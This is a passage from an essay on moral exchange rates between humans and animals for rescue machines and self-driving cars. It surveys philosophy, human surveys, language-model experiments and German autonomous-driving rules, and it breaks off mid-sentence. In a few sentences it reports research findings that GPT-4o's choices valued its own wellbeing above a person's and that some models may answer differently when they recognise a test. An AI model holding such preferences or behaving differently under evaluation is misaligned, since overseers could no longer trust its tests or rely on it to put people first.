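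The model shows clearly where the cycle comes from, but it doesn't settle which group to save when all three are in danger at once. Voorhoeve's rule does. If a fire threatens the person, the cats and the lobsters, and a machine can save only one group, the strongest claim competing with each lobster's is the person's. The lobsters' claims are therefore irrelevant, and the 100 cats outweigh the person by 1,200 to 1,000. If the person were not in the building, the machine would save the lobsters. The presence of a person whom the machine won't save thus determines whether the cats or the lobsters live. Voorhoeve accepts such results, arguing that a claim's relevance depends on which claims it competes with.

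The problem gets worse when a machine learns about its options one at a time, as often happens. A rescue robot might be heading for a room that contains the person and a dog, whose weight is also 12. It hears about the 100 cats in another room and turns towards them, because 1,200 is greater than 1,012. Then it hears about the 5,000 lobsters and turns again. By now the dog's end of the first room has collapsed, but the robot can still reach the person. It goes back, since the lobsters aren't relevant to her. The robot has followed the rule at every step and saved only the person, when it could have saved the dog too if it had ignored the cats and lobsters.

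The designer could tell the robot never to return to a worse version of an option it gave up. The robot would then have to save the lobsters and let the person die, which is the result limited aggregation was supposed to prevent. Planning the whole rescue in advance would avoid the problem, but only if the robot knew about every room at the start.

### Mixed groups and small risks

Patrick Tomlin criticized limited aggregation in 2017 using cases where each side has claims of different strengths. The weights above let us adapt his criticism to animals. Suppose one room contains a person and 1,000 lobsters, and another contains 90 cats and 2,000 lobsters. In the first room, the strongest claim competing with the lobsters' is a cat's, so Voorhoeve's rule counts them, for a total of 1,300. In the second room, the lobsters compete with a person, so the rule ignores them and the total is 1,080.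 The first room has the higher total, so the machine should save it.

| Lobsters counted | Person and 1,000 lobsters | 90 cats and 2,000 lobsters |
|---|---|---|
| In both rooms | 1,300 | 1,680 |
| In neither room | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Under Voorhoeve's rule | 1,300 | 1,080 |

The second room wins whether all the lobsters count or none do. It loses only because the rule counts the lobsters in just one of the rooms, which is hard to reconcile with giving equal claims equal consideration.

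We could instead compare every claim with the strongest one in the whole building, so that all lobsters get the same treatment, but then adding a person to a room can make a machine abandon it. If one room contains 5,000 lobsters and the other 100 cats, the machine should save the lobsters under this rule. If a person then runs into the lobsters' room, the lobsters stop being relevant, and the totals become 1,000 for that room and 1,200 for the cats. The machine should then let the person and all the lobsters die. This is absurd, since the only change is that the first room contains someone else to save.

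Victor Tadros has defended a more local form of relevance, in which a claim too weak to count against the other side's strongest claim can still count against that side's weaker ones. In the first case, 1,000 of the lobsters in the second room would cancel the 1,000 in the first, and the cats would then outweigh the person by 1,080 to 1,000. This seems an improvement, but it doesn't remove the cycle, because each group in the cycle contains only one kind of animal.

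Joe Horton argues that losses should always add, and one of his objections to limited aggregation is about risk. Many people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to cure a migraine, and it seems right to give one of them a pill that carries that risk. If a million people take the pill, a million migraines are cured and about one person dies. But limited aggregation forbids letting one person die to cure a million migraines. A doctor who gives out the pills one at a time could therefore bring about an outcome that the theory forbids choosing in a single decision.

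One reply is to judge each person's claim by their prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Everyone who takes the pill gains more in expectation than they lose, so nobody has a strong complaint against it.

That reply doesn't work between species, because one species bears the risk and another gets the benefit. Suppose a delivery robot can swerve to avoid killing 100 lobsters, at a one-in-a-million risk of killing a pedestrian. If it multiplies the pedestrian's loss by that risk, her claim falls to 0.001, less than a single lobster's 0.3, and the robot should swerve. A million robots doing this would save 100 million lobsters and kill about one person, although on the same theory no number of lobsters is worth a human life. If the robot doesn't discount her claim, it must let any number of lobsters die to avoid the slightest risk of killing a person, and limited aggregation becomes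 as extreme as lexical priority.

### A species with much larger lives

Lohmar objects instead to the idea that tiny benefits are never relevant to large ones. He calls a species "low-welfare" if its members can gain or lose only a tiny fraction of the welfare humans can, for instance less than 0.1% over a lifetime. If tiny benefits are irrelevant, no number of such animals can outweigh a human life, just as no number of headaches can.

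Suppose there were a species whose members stood to us as we stand to insects. They might feel far more intensely than we do, or have ordinary feelings but live for millions of years. Saving one would do a million times as much good as the largest possible benefit to a human. With the same resources, we could save a billion people, which would do 1,000 times as much good as saving the creature. But the benefit to each person is tiny compared with the benefit to the creature, so if tiny benefits are irrelevant, we should save the creature and let the billion people die. Lohmar thinks this is clearly wrong, and almost everyone would agree. The case is a good test because hardly anyone has a selfish reason to want it to support a particular answer about insects.

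Lohmar finds it "suspiciously convenient" for a defender to put human lives above some absolute threshold of importance and insects' lives below it, since members of the larger species would presumably put the threshold just above us. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong have the same suspicion about moral status, because people who claim that humans are above every threshold that matters rarely allow for a higher one that humans fail to reach. Claiming that some human goods are lexically superior to anything an insect can have does not help either, because the larger species might have goods that are lexically superior to ours.

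Lohmar also gives two direct arguments for counting small animals, the first of which is about fairness. People disagree about whether a rescuer may prefer a healthy person to a disabled person who would have less welfare, but it would obviously be unfair to save one healthy person instead of disabled people, however many there were. He thinks saving one human instead of small animals, however many there are, is unfair to the animals in the same way. The headache sufferers are not treated unfairly in this way when a rescuer saves a life instead of relieving their headaches.

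The second argument is about empathy. A few more weeks of life may seem trivial to us, but they may be a large part of all a small animal can ever have. This argument is weaker for insects that can't value their own future. Lohmar answers that we can ask what attitude would be appropriate for a being in their position, even if they can't hold it.

### Lohmar's principle and two tests

These arguments lead Lohmar to compare benefits by both absolute size, which is how much welfare a benefit adds, and relative size, which is that amount as a share of the welfare the individual can have. Absolute size alone would make humans irrelevant to the larger species. Relative size alone would make human headaches irrelevant to a bee's life, so a machine would have to save one bee rather than spare all of humanity a headache. Lohmar therefore proposes that one benefit is relevant to another if it is large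 enough by comparison in either absolute or relative terms.

He tentatively proposes the principle, which gives the results he wants. Headaches can outweigh a bee's life but not a human life. Enough bees' lives can outweigh a human life, and enough human lives can outweigh a life in the larger species.

Judging relevance by the relative size of a loss leads back to a weighted count in most choices about whose life to save. An animal with most of its life ahead of it loses nearly everything by dying, so its loss is relatively large whatever its species. The lobsters' deaths are therefore relevant when weighed against the cat's or the person's, and the earlier cycle disappears because the 5,000 lobsters outweigh the person. Lohmar resolves the conflict among the three claims by giving up the third.

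But a new cycle appears when lives compete with headaches. Lohmar supposes that saving a bee's life and relieving a headache produce equal amounts of welfare. Suppose also that two million bees outweigh one human life. Then:

- two million bees outweigh one person's life, because a bee's death is relevant in relative terms;
- three million headaches outweigh two million bees, because a headache is relevant to a bee's death in absolute terms;
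- one person's life outweighs three million headaches, because a headache is not relevant to a human death in either way.

A machine that followed Lohmar's principle could therefore go around in circles like the rescue robot.

The principle also has trouble with short extensions of life. Suppose a fly that lives for a month has ten days left, and each of its days contains 0.013 times as much welfare as a person's. Saving the fly adds as much welfare as 0.13 days of human life, and giving a person one extra day adds more than seven times as much. But ten days is a third of the fly's life, while one day is a tiny part of a person's. On Lohmar's principle, a machine should therefore let a young person die to save enough flies, but not to give other people an extra day each, however many they are. Lohmar could appeal to empathy again, since the fly is losing so much of what it could ever have,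 but the result is still strange, because each of those people would gain more than a fly does.

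## What people and language models choose

Most people have a rough sense of how different lives compare, even if they have never thought about exchange rates. Researchers have asked both people and language models whom they would save in imaginary rescues. Most adults prefer to save more lives rather than fewer, and people rather than animals. Language models, which learn from what people write, mostly do too, but their answers can change a great deal with the details of the question.

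### The Moral Machine

The largest survey used the Moral Machine, a website that a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors saw a runaway self-driving car that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The groups varied in number, age, gender and other features, and some included cats and dogs. Scientific American reported that about 2.3 million people had judged nearly 40 million scenarios by the time the team published its results in 2018.

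Players strongly preferred to save humans over pets and groups over lone people. They also favored children over the elderly and law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers. The players were not a representative sample of humanity. Among the half million who gave demographic details, men outnumbered women three to one, and the most common age was 18.

Each scenario varied several features at once. To isolate one, the team compared how often players spared characters with and without it, averaging over the other features. This shows how consistently players favored humans over pets, but not how many pets they thought a person was worth. A player who thinks a person is worth five dogs and one who thinks the number is five million would make the same choice between one person and one dog. The preference for humans also had exceptions. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, complained that players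 put dogs ahead of criminals.

### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine made players choose between the two groups. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can also choose to treat both groups equally. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how designers should program self-driving cars. Some participants had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, while the others also had the equal-treatment option.

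When people had to choose, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it. In another of the studies, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that took into account factors like the number of people at risk to one that also took into account their age, gender and status.

In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's article, the Moral Machine team pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have been worded as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had run a second study with more neutral wording, and most people still chose equal treatment for gender, fitness and status. But on half the questions, support for equal treatment was at least 16 percentage points lower than before.

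Both sides found that the number of lives matters to people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to all of Bigman and Gray's eight questions except the one about saving more or fewer people. They didn't ask about humans and pets, but the Moral Machine team had data on that. After playing, users could set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, equal treatment was the most common setting for gender and fitness, but not for humans against pets or for the number of lives. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the settings, but the pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider.

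The public therefore seems to support something close to a head count among people, with some exceptions for age and lawbreaking. It doesn't support extending the head count to pets.

### One person or a hundred dogs

Measuring an exchange rate between humans and animals requires varying the numbers of each. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020), in *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, did this with two sinking boats, only one of which could be saved. One boat held a person and the other held 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs. In other versions, one boat held a dog and the other held 2, 10 or 100 people. The study included seven of these dilemmas about dogs and seven about pigs. Participants could also answer "can't decide". The researchers asked four more questions, such as one person against ten plates, to check that children weren't just picking the larger number.

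The final samples contained 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 American adults. Their answers to some of the questions were as follows.

| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One person or one dog | 35% person, 28% dog | 85% person, 8% dog |
| One person or one pig | 57% person, 18% pig | 93% person, 3% pig |
| One person or 100 dogs | 71% dogs | 61% person |

The paper's abstract says that "almost all" adults chose to save one person over 100 dogs or pigs, but only 61% did so when the animals were dogs. The rest chose the dogs or couldn't decide.

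Wilks and colleagues combined the seven answers about each species into a score. Each dilemma is worth log₂(2*x*) points, where *x* is the larger number of beings, so it is worth 1 point when *x* is 1, 2 points for 2, about 4.32 for 10 and about 7.64 for 100. The logarithm keeps the largest groups from dominating the score, since choosing one person over 100 dogs earns more than choosing one person over ten, but not ten times more. Scores range from about −14.96 for someone who always saves the animals to 14.96 (1 + 2 + 4.32 + 7.64) for someone who always saves the people.

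A score of zero means that a person and an animal count equally, so a head count scores zero. A weighted count scores more as the exchange rate rises:

| One person is worth | Saves one person over | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dog | No dogs (tie at one) | 0 |
| 5 dogs | 1 or 2 dogs | 3 |
| 50 dogs | 1, 2 or 10 dogs | 7.32 |
| More than 100 dogs | 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs | 14.96 |

Adults averaged 9.89 for dogs and 12.3 for pigs. Children averaged 4.58 for pigs and 0.24 for dogs, and the dog average is almost exactly the score that counting heads would give. Children's scores varied widely, though, so this average doesn't show that most of them count heads. Children who regularly spent time with dogs averaged −2.26, meaning they leaned towards the dogs, while other children averaged 2.40.

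Children might have been expressing affection for dogs rather than a moral judgment, so in a second study the researchers asked which boat "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would save. The children's averages rose slightly, to 1.74 for dogs and 5.15 for pigs, but stayed far below those of adults. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* notes that a Polish study has since replicated the difference between children and adults.

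Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent people, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so different beliefs about animal minds don't explain why adults favored people much more than children did. Wilks and colleagues suggest that children pick up the belief that humans are special from society, probably during adolescence. That would explain adults' choices but wouldn't show whether they are right, because people learn both true and false things from society.

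### People and chimpanzees

A person differs from a dog in species, intelligence, lifespan and much else. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried to separate species from mental capacity by describing cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees with either lower or higher capacities. Those with higher capacities had some language, could make basic plans and had a basic sense of right and wrong. Participants were told that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all the humans and chimpanzees could suffer equally. They then decided who should get the only dose of a life-saving medicine.

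The results below come from 250 American adults.

| Human and chimpanzee | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lower capacity | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Both higher capacity | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Human higher | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Chimpanzee higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

Most participants saved the human in every case, so capacity can't be their main reason. But it had some influence, because the share who saved the human was about 20 percentage points lower when the chimpanzee was more capable than the human than when it was less capable. In a second study, some chimpanzees had mental capacities equal to or greater than an ordinary person's. When the chimpanzee was more capable than the human, an average of 53.3% still saved the human and 28.9% saved the chimpanzee.

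Participants may not have fully believed that the chimpanzee and the human had equal capacities. Caviola and colleagues excluded anyone who rated the chimpanzee's capacities clearly below those of the matching human, but some of the rest could still have imagined that the human had an unmentioned ability, or a family who would grieve. However, *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reviews studies in which people gave humans more protection than animals even when the humans had no capacity for suffering.

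Later studies asked what members of other species should do. Many participants thought everyone should put their own species first, a view similar to Bernard Williams's appeal to loyalty. Some also thought humans were more valuable in an absolute sense. Only the second view would give an AI a reason to favor people.

### An experiment with mice

All these choices were imaginary, and people may act differently when they think the stakes are real. The British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour* (2018) describes an experiment by Dries Bostyn and colleagues at Ghent University. Just under 200 people came to the laboratory one at a time and saw two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The researchers said that in 20 seconds a machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the participant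 pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock.

In one experiment, people were more willing to press a button that would harm one mouse to spare five when they believed that real mice would suffer. Of those who believed this, 16% did not press the button. In another group, who only imagined the choice, 34% said they would not press it.

Two weeks earlier, all the participants had answered ten trolley-style dilemmas about people. Their answers were related to what they chose in the imaginary version of the mouse experiment, but not to whether they pressed the real button. Among people who pressed the button, though, those who had been more willing to sacrifice one person for several pressed it faster and felt less doubt.

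The experiment supports counting animals of the same species, at least when the harm is a shock. It doesn't test exchange rates between species, because every animal was a mouse. Some participants may also have suspected a trick. Still, the experiment is a reason to be careful about treating answers to a game like Agarwal's as predictions of what the players would do.

### Language models in the same tests

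In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave the boat and medicine dilemmas to seven language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. They asked each question 50 times, and again whenever an answer was invalid. Most of the models' developers have since released newer models, which may answer differently.

(The paper gives the number of boat dilemmas as both eighteen and fourteen. Wilks and colleagues' original set had eighteen questions, but four were the extra ones, so only fourteen count towards the scores.)

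| Who answered | Average score, people against dogs | Average score, people against pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.24 | 4.58 |
| Adults | 9.89 | 12.30 |
| Qwen3 | 13.41 | 14.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.35 | 14.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.46 | 14.96 |
| The other four models | 14.96 | 14.96 |

The models nearly always saved one person, even when the alternative was saving 100 animals. If they were following a weighted count, a dog or a pig would have less than a hundredth of a person's weight. This is much lower than Rethink Priorities' estimates suggest. Using its median estimate for pigs, eight pigs would outweigh a person if each pig had ten years left and the person had forty. The choices also fit lexical priority for humans, under which no number of pigs would outweigh a person. The test stops at 100 animals, so it can't distinguish the two policies.

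The medicine dilemmas gave a very different result. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, all seven models answered every time that saving either was equally right. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven favored the chimpanzee, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick stayed neutral. When the human was more capable, every model except Llama favored the human. (Jotautaitė and colleagues appear to have swapped two of the human averages that they took from Caviola and colleagues. With the correct figure, Claude favored the more capable human about as strongly as people did, not more strongly.)

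The two results are compatible if the models give weight to mental capacity instead of species. A dog or a pig would then count for very little because it can't plan or use language, while a sufficiently capable chimpanzee could count for as much as a person. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest this explanation. Weighting lives this way would be closer to Kagan's hierarchy than to Singer's equal consideration of interests, because the instructions said that all the individuals could suffer equally.

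When the choice was between two humans, every model except Llama favored the more capable one, while 67.2% of Caviola and colleagues' participants said that saving either was equally right. An AI that weighted lives by capacity, as these models appeared to, would therefore give people with cognitive disabilities lower priority in a rescue.

But the medicine results might have a simpler explanation, which is that models treated mental capacity as important because the question described it in detail and gave almost no other information about the individuals. Jotautaitė and colleagues recommend testing whether models would respond in the same way to a clearly irrelevant feature. If they favored a cuter chimpanzee just as strongly, the results would show little about mental capacity. Llama chose the midpoint in all six dilemmas, which could reflect a strong belief in equality or just a habit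 of choosing the middle of a scale.

The models might also have seen the published surveys during training. Some recent models can recognize a test and may answer it differently from a real request.

### What models say about animals

Other tests in the same paper make it harder to attribute one consistent view to the models. A questionnaire measured agreement with putting humans first, using statements such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". People's agreement averaged about 3.6 out of 7, while the models' ranged from 1.8 to 3.3. The models therefore expressed less bias against animals than people did, yet favored humans more strongly in the boat scenarios.

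Jotautaitė and colleagues also showed 17 models about 1,000 remarks by imaginary speakers, such as someone praising a pigskin jacket. The models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating by species), but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned 49% of the remarks about fur and 28% of those about meat. Wearing fur is also more controversial than eating meat in Western countries.

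Models treated dogs and pigs alike in one test and very differently in another. Asked to choose between one dog and one pig in the sinking boats, they mostly expressed no preference, while both children and adults favored the dog. In a separate test, researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating animals. The models complied 59.4% of the time on average when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin.

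These answers don't strictly contradict each other. Someone could think a pig's life matters as much as a dog's and still discuss pork, because eating pigs is legal and common. But a designer who saw only the boat results would conclude that the models treat dogs and pigs equally, and would predict their responses to requests about food poorly.

### Five models on the lobsters

Opper's *Oh no! A trolley is heading towards 5 lobsters* records a discussion of Agarwal's own case among five more recent models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6 voted to leave the lever alone and spare the cat, while Kimi K2.5 voted to pull it and save the lobsters.

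Kimi argued that each of the five lobsters has its own interest in staying alive and loses everything by dying, even if the cat suffers more intensely. Nobody can reliably compare how much the animals feel, and research suggests that crustaceans are more sophisticated than people used to think, so Kimi recommended preventing the greater number of deaths as a precaution. (The section on uncertain weights explains why uncertainty alone doesn't justify this recommendation.) Kimi added that leaving the lever alone is also a choice, and that people may favor the cat only because they find it more appealing.

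The last two points are reasonable. A player who lets the trolley run knows what will happen, and affection for cats is not evidence about what lobsters feel. But correcting for that affection wouldn't make the animals equal. The claim about separate interests is also incomplete, because five separate interests can differ in strength.

The majority gave two reasons for sparing the cat. One was that a cat probably has a much richer mental life than a lobster, so counting each animal as one is a mistake. To support this, Claude and Grok objected that a head count would sacrifice a person to save a few insects. The other reason was that pulling the lever kills the cat, whereas not pulling it only lets the lobsters die.

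GPT-5.4's answer was the most careful. It treated uncertainty about lobsters as a reason to give them some weight, but not to count them as a cat's equals, and concluded that five lobsters do not clearly outweigh one cat. That judgment is defensible, though Rethink Priorities' mean estimates for similar animals suggest that the five lobsters would outweigh the cat.

Some of the other arguments were weaker:

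- Claude stated that lobsters have no centralized brain, which is at best misleading.
- Gemini put the cat's capacity for fear and pain orders of magnitude above a lobster's. Neuron counts would support that, but Rethink Priorities' combined medians imply a ratio of only about 14 between a pig and a crayfish.
- Grok claimed that pulling the lever violates the doctrine of double effect. That doctrine distinguishes harm that someone intends from harm that they only foresee, and the cat's death is not a means of saving the lobsters.

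The insect example is a good objection to a head count that includes insects, but it doesn't show that a lobster has less than a fifth of a cat's moral weight.

Opper's result is also weak evidence of how these models usually choose. It comes from one session on a company's website, and the models were shown one another's answers before the final vote. Claude and Grok both cited the consensus among the models as a reason to keep their votes, so the four votes were not independent. In the 2025 experiment with Apple's model and three others, all four sent the trolley over the unnamed cat to save the lobsters. The change could be because the later models value lobsters differently, or because of the wording or the discussion.

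The recorded reasons may not be what determined the votes. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave dozens of models 640 dilemmas about self-driving cars and human victims. Models tended to appeal to duties and fairness when they reasoned before choosing, but more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, when they explained their choice afterwards. Since a model's explanation can depend on whether it comes before or after the choice, a designer can't simply infer the model's rule from it.

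### Calculating exchange rates from choices

Another approach is to ignore the explanations and calculate what a model's choices imply. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes. From many choices, they estimated a number for each outcome, called its utility, which is higher when the model chooses that outcome more often.

The method allows for some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

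Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If both spreads are 1 and *x* is ahead by 1, the model chooses *x* about 76% of the time.

To get an exchange rate, the researchers varied the quantities and fitted a curve of the form

utility of *n* lives = *a* × ln(*n*) + *b*,

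with separate values of *a* and *b* for each kind of life. The exchange rate then comes from finding quantities with equal utilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's utility for saving *n* lobsters is 0.8 × ln(*n*) and its utility for saving *n* cats is 1.6 + ln(*n*). Saving one cat then has the same utility as saving about 7.4 lobsters, so the model should prefer one cat to five lobsters, but eight lobsters to one cat. Saving ten cats has the same utility as saving about 131 lobsters, or 13 per cat. Each additional life adds less utility than the one before, and the exchange rate between the species changes with the size of the groups. A weighted count has a single exchange rate, so this model wouldn't be following one.

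Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent choices, as though they had definite values. Some of these values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's.

Critics have objected that the wording of the questions and the order of the options can change such results. For example, a model that tends to pick the first option might choose the lobsters 90% of the time when they come first and 30% of the time when the cat comes first. The average, 60%, looks like a mild preference for the lobsters, although the order has a far larger effect than the animals do. If the model always picked the first option, the average would be 50%, and the model would appear to value the two outcomes equally.

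Forcing a choice can also create a preference that few people would endorse. When Bigman and Gray's participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women. With both spreads at 1, the formula above gives women a lead of about 1.64, larger than the lead that produces a 76% preference. Yet almost everyone in the other group chose to treat men and women equally. GPT-4o's apparent preference for Japanese lives could partly have the same cause, if the model would have chosen equal treatment when given that option.

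Varying the numbers helps distinguish a tie-breaker from a difference in weight. Someone who counts men and women equally and uses gender only to break ties will save two men over one woman. Someone who saves one woman over five men must be giving the woman more weight or following some other rule that favors her. A calculated exchange rate of ten to one is less convincing evidence than a direct choice of one life over nine, because the calculation also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the choices.

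### Working out the rule behind the choices

We can infer very little about a rule from a single choice. For example, GPT-5.4 voted to spare the cat both because it gave lobsters less weight and because pulling the lever would kill the cat. Swapping the tracks would help show which reason mattered more.

Asking about several quantities narrows the range of possible weights. Suppose a model saves a cat over 13 lobsters but not over 14, and over two hens but not over three. A cat is then worth between 13 and 14 lobsters and between two and three hens, so a hen is worth between about 4.3 and 7 lobsters. If the model follows a weighted count, it should save one hen over four lobsters, and eight lobsters over one hen. If it saves the hen over 50 lobsters, its choices don't fit any fixed set of weights.

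The boat dilemmas allow a rough version of this check. People favored humans over pigs more strongly than over dogs, and favored dogs over pigs, which fits a ranking of humans, then dogs, then pigs. The models' answers fit giving dogs and pigs equal weight, far below a human's. But nearly all the models' scores were at or near the maximum, so the test could have missed a large difference between dogs and pigs. A model that valued a person at 200 dogs or 20,000 pigs would also have scored the maximum for both animals.

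Testing larger numbers would narrow the possible rules but leave more than one. A model that saves one person rather than a billion lobsters could be following lexical priority, limited aggregation or a weighted count with a tiny weight for lobsters. Adding chimpanzees, monkeys and cats between people and lobsters could distinguish some of these rules, because lexical priority implies a sharp break somewhere in the sequence and limited aggregation can produce circular choices.

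Asking one model a question 50 times is more like asking one person 50 times than asking 50 people, so it can show how stable an answer is but not how widely a view is shared. A stable answer may come from a very simple rule. In a study described in Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*, Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu gave four models choices between important values, such as worker safety and protecting the environment. The models rated these choices as very difficult but made the same choice in almost every trial, always putting human safety first.

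Kidd concludes that the models only appear to struggle with the dilemma. That may be right, but consistent answers don't prove it. A judge can find a case hard and still reach the same verdict every time she considers the same evidence, and a machine that counts lives should also be consistent. A better test is to change details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the options, and then details that should, such as the number of workers at risk. If the answer changes in the first case or never changes in the second, the model probably isn't weighing the things it describes.

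The models in the Apple experiment spared the cat when it was called Henry, and Wilks and colleagues mention research suggesting that people also value named individuals more. A designer who wanted a machine to choose as people do might keep this effect, but one who wanted it to count lives would have to remove it, because a cat has as much to lose whether or not the question includes its name.

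## Rules written for machines

Some lawmakers have already limited which policies a company can choose for its self-driving cars. The Bundestag's research service describes Germany as a pioneer in legislating for automated driving. German rules cover people, animals and property, so they can be compared with head counts and weighted counts.

### The German ethics commission

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 experts, including lawyers, philosophers, car executives and a bishop, to write ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced twenty rules, three of which concern crashes that a car can't avoid:

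- **Rule 7** gives human life top priority. Cars must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person.
- **Rule 8** covers choices between one human life and another. The commission thought that these depend too much on the situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer.
- **Rule 9** bans any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also bans "offsetting" victims against one another, but it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

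Rule 7 is a strong form of lexical priority because it protects people from injury as well as death. Under the rule, if a car could avoid bruising a cyclist only by running over twenty dogs, it should run over the dogs. Eggel and Martin would reject that, because they rank serious animal interests above trivial human ones.

The commission knew that a fixed order can go wrong. Hitting a road tanker counts only as property damage, but the oil spill might injure people, and other property damage could cut off a city's electricity. The commission adopted the order anyway because cars could apply it with foreseeable technology and because it would probably prevent the most harm in most accidents.

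The commission's report has one paragraph on animals. The commission argued that they deserve protection because they are sentient, although they can't have the same status as humans. If nobody will be injured, a car should protect "highly developed animals" even if that means simple, calculable damage to property. Under this rule, a car should scrape a parked van rather than hit a dog. The rule will seldom apply at higher speeds, because hitting a van could injure the passengers.

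### The hijacked plane

The commission's ban on offsetting victims follows the *Judgment of 15 February 2006* of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), on a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers were going to use it as a weapon.

Suppose such a plane carries 100 innocent people and is heading for a building with 1,000 people inside. If the air force does nothing, all 1,100 die. If it shoots the plane down over open country, only the 100 die, a few minutes sooner. Counting lives favors shooting the plane down, and counting life-years favors it even more strongly. Otsuka's skeptic, who compares losses one person at a time, should agree, because someone in the building stands to lose decades, while each passenger would lose only minutes.

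The court nevertheless ruled that the state may not kill the passengers. It held that shooting them down would treat them as mere objects in an operation to save others, and so violate their human dignity. It also rejected several arguments for an exception:

- The passengers did not agree to be shot down by boarding. The court called this idea "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- It makes no difference that they may be doomed anyway, because human dignity doesn't depend on how long someone has left to live. Officials on the ground also can't usually be sure that the passengers are doomed.
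- The passengers are not part of the weapon, and to describe them that way is to treat them as things.
- The state has a duty to protect the people in the building, but it may do so only by constitutional means.

The court's idea of treating someone as an object is broader than the one philosophers often use to distinguish the surgeon from the player at the lever. Shooting down the plane would protect the people in the building just as well if there were no passengers aboard, so it doesn't use the passengers in that narrower sense. The ruling is therefore closer to a strict constraint against killing the innocent than to a ban on using them.

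The court thought that shooting down a plane with only the attackers aboard could be compatible with their dignity and right to life, because they created the danger and can end it at any time by turning away. (It still struck down the whole provision, because the federal government had no power to enact it.) Neither a head count nor a weighted count of the kind described so far would treat attackers differently from passengers, because neither depends on who caused the danger.

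### Saving more people without trading lives

The commission wanted lawmakers to respect this judgment, though it noted that some lawyers and philosophers dispute it. It also distinguished programming a car from shooting down a particular plane. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in the car's path. If the software lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest at that point, including the people it later kills. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

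Taurek accepted much the same argument for the rescue ship and the volcano, and it has the same weakness here. Suppose that in each of 100 emergencies a car must hit either a person walking alone or a group of three. In 50 of them the car is initially heading for the lone person, and in the other 50 it is heading for the group.

| Programming | Lone walkers killed | People in groups killed | Total |
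|---|---|---|---|
| Never swerve | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Always spare the larger number | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four people in an emergency is safer if cars spare the larger number, because their risk of dying falls from 1/2 to 1/4. For someone who always walks alone, the risk rises from 1/2 to 1. Lone walkers are like the minority who live permanently at the south end of the island. They might still be safer than they are among human drivers if the cars have far fewer emergencies, but the programming doesn't meet the commission's requirement to reduce everyone's risk "in equal measure".

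The commission classed every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong, even when the programming that led to it was justified, and it did not conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. The manufacturer would not be liable if it had done everything that could reasonably be expected, as with a death caused by a faulty airbag. This position is workable in law, but it does not give engineers a clear answer. Software that minimizes the number of victims will sometimes steer towards one person to spare three, and it is hard to see how that differs from offsetting victims against one another.

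The members could not fully agree about cases in which several people are already in danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible. Choosing the course in which the fewest people would die seemed reasonable to them, but they recommended further study. Most philosophers in the debate over Taurek would consider this the easiest case.

Rule 9 also limits counting by barring people who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing people who don't. If a car's three passengers will die unless it mounts the sidewalk and kills one bystander, the rule protects the bystander.

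### From guidelines to law

Germany put some of these ideas into law in 2021. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill on autonomous driving, required driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that

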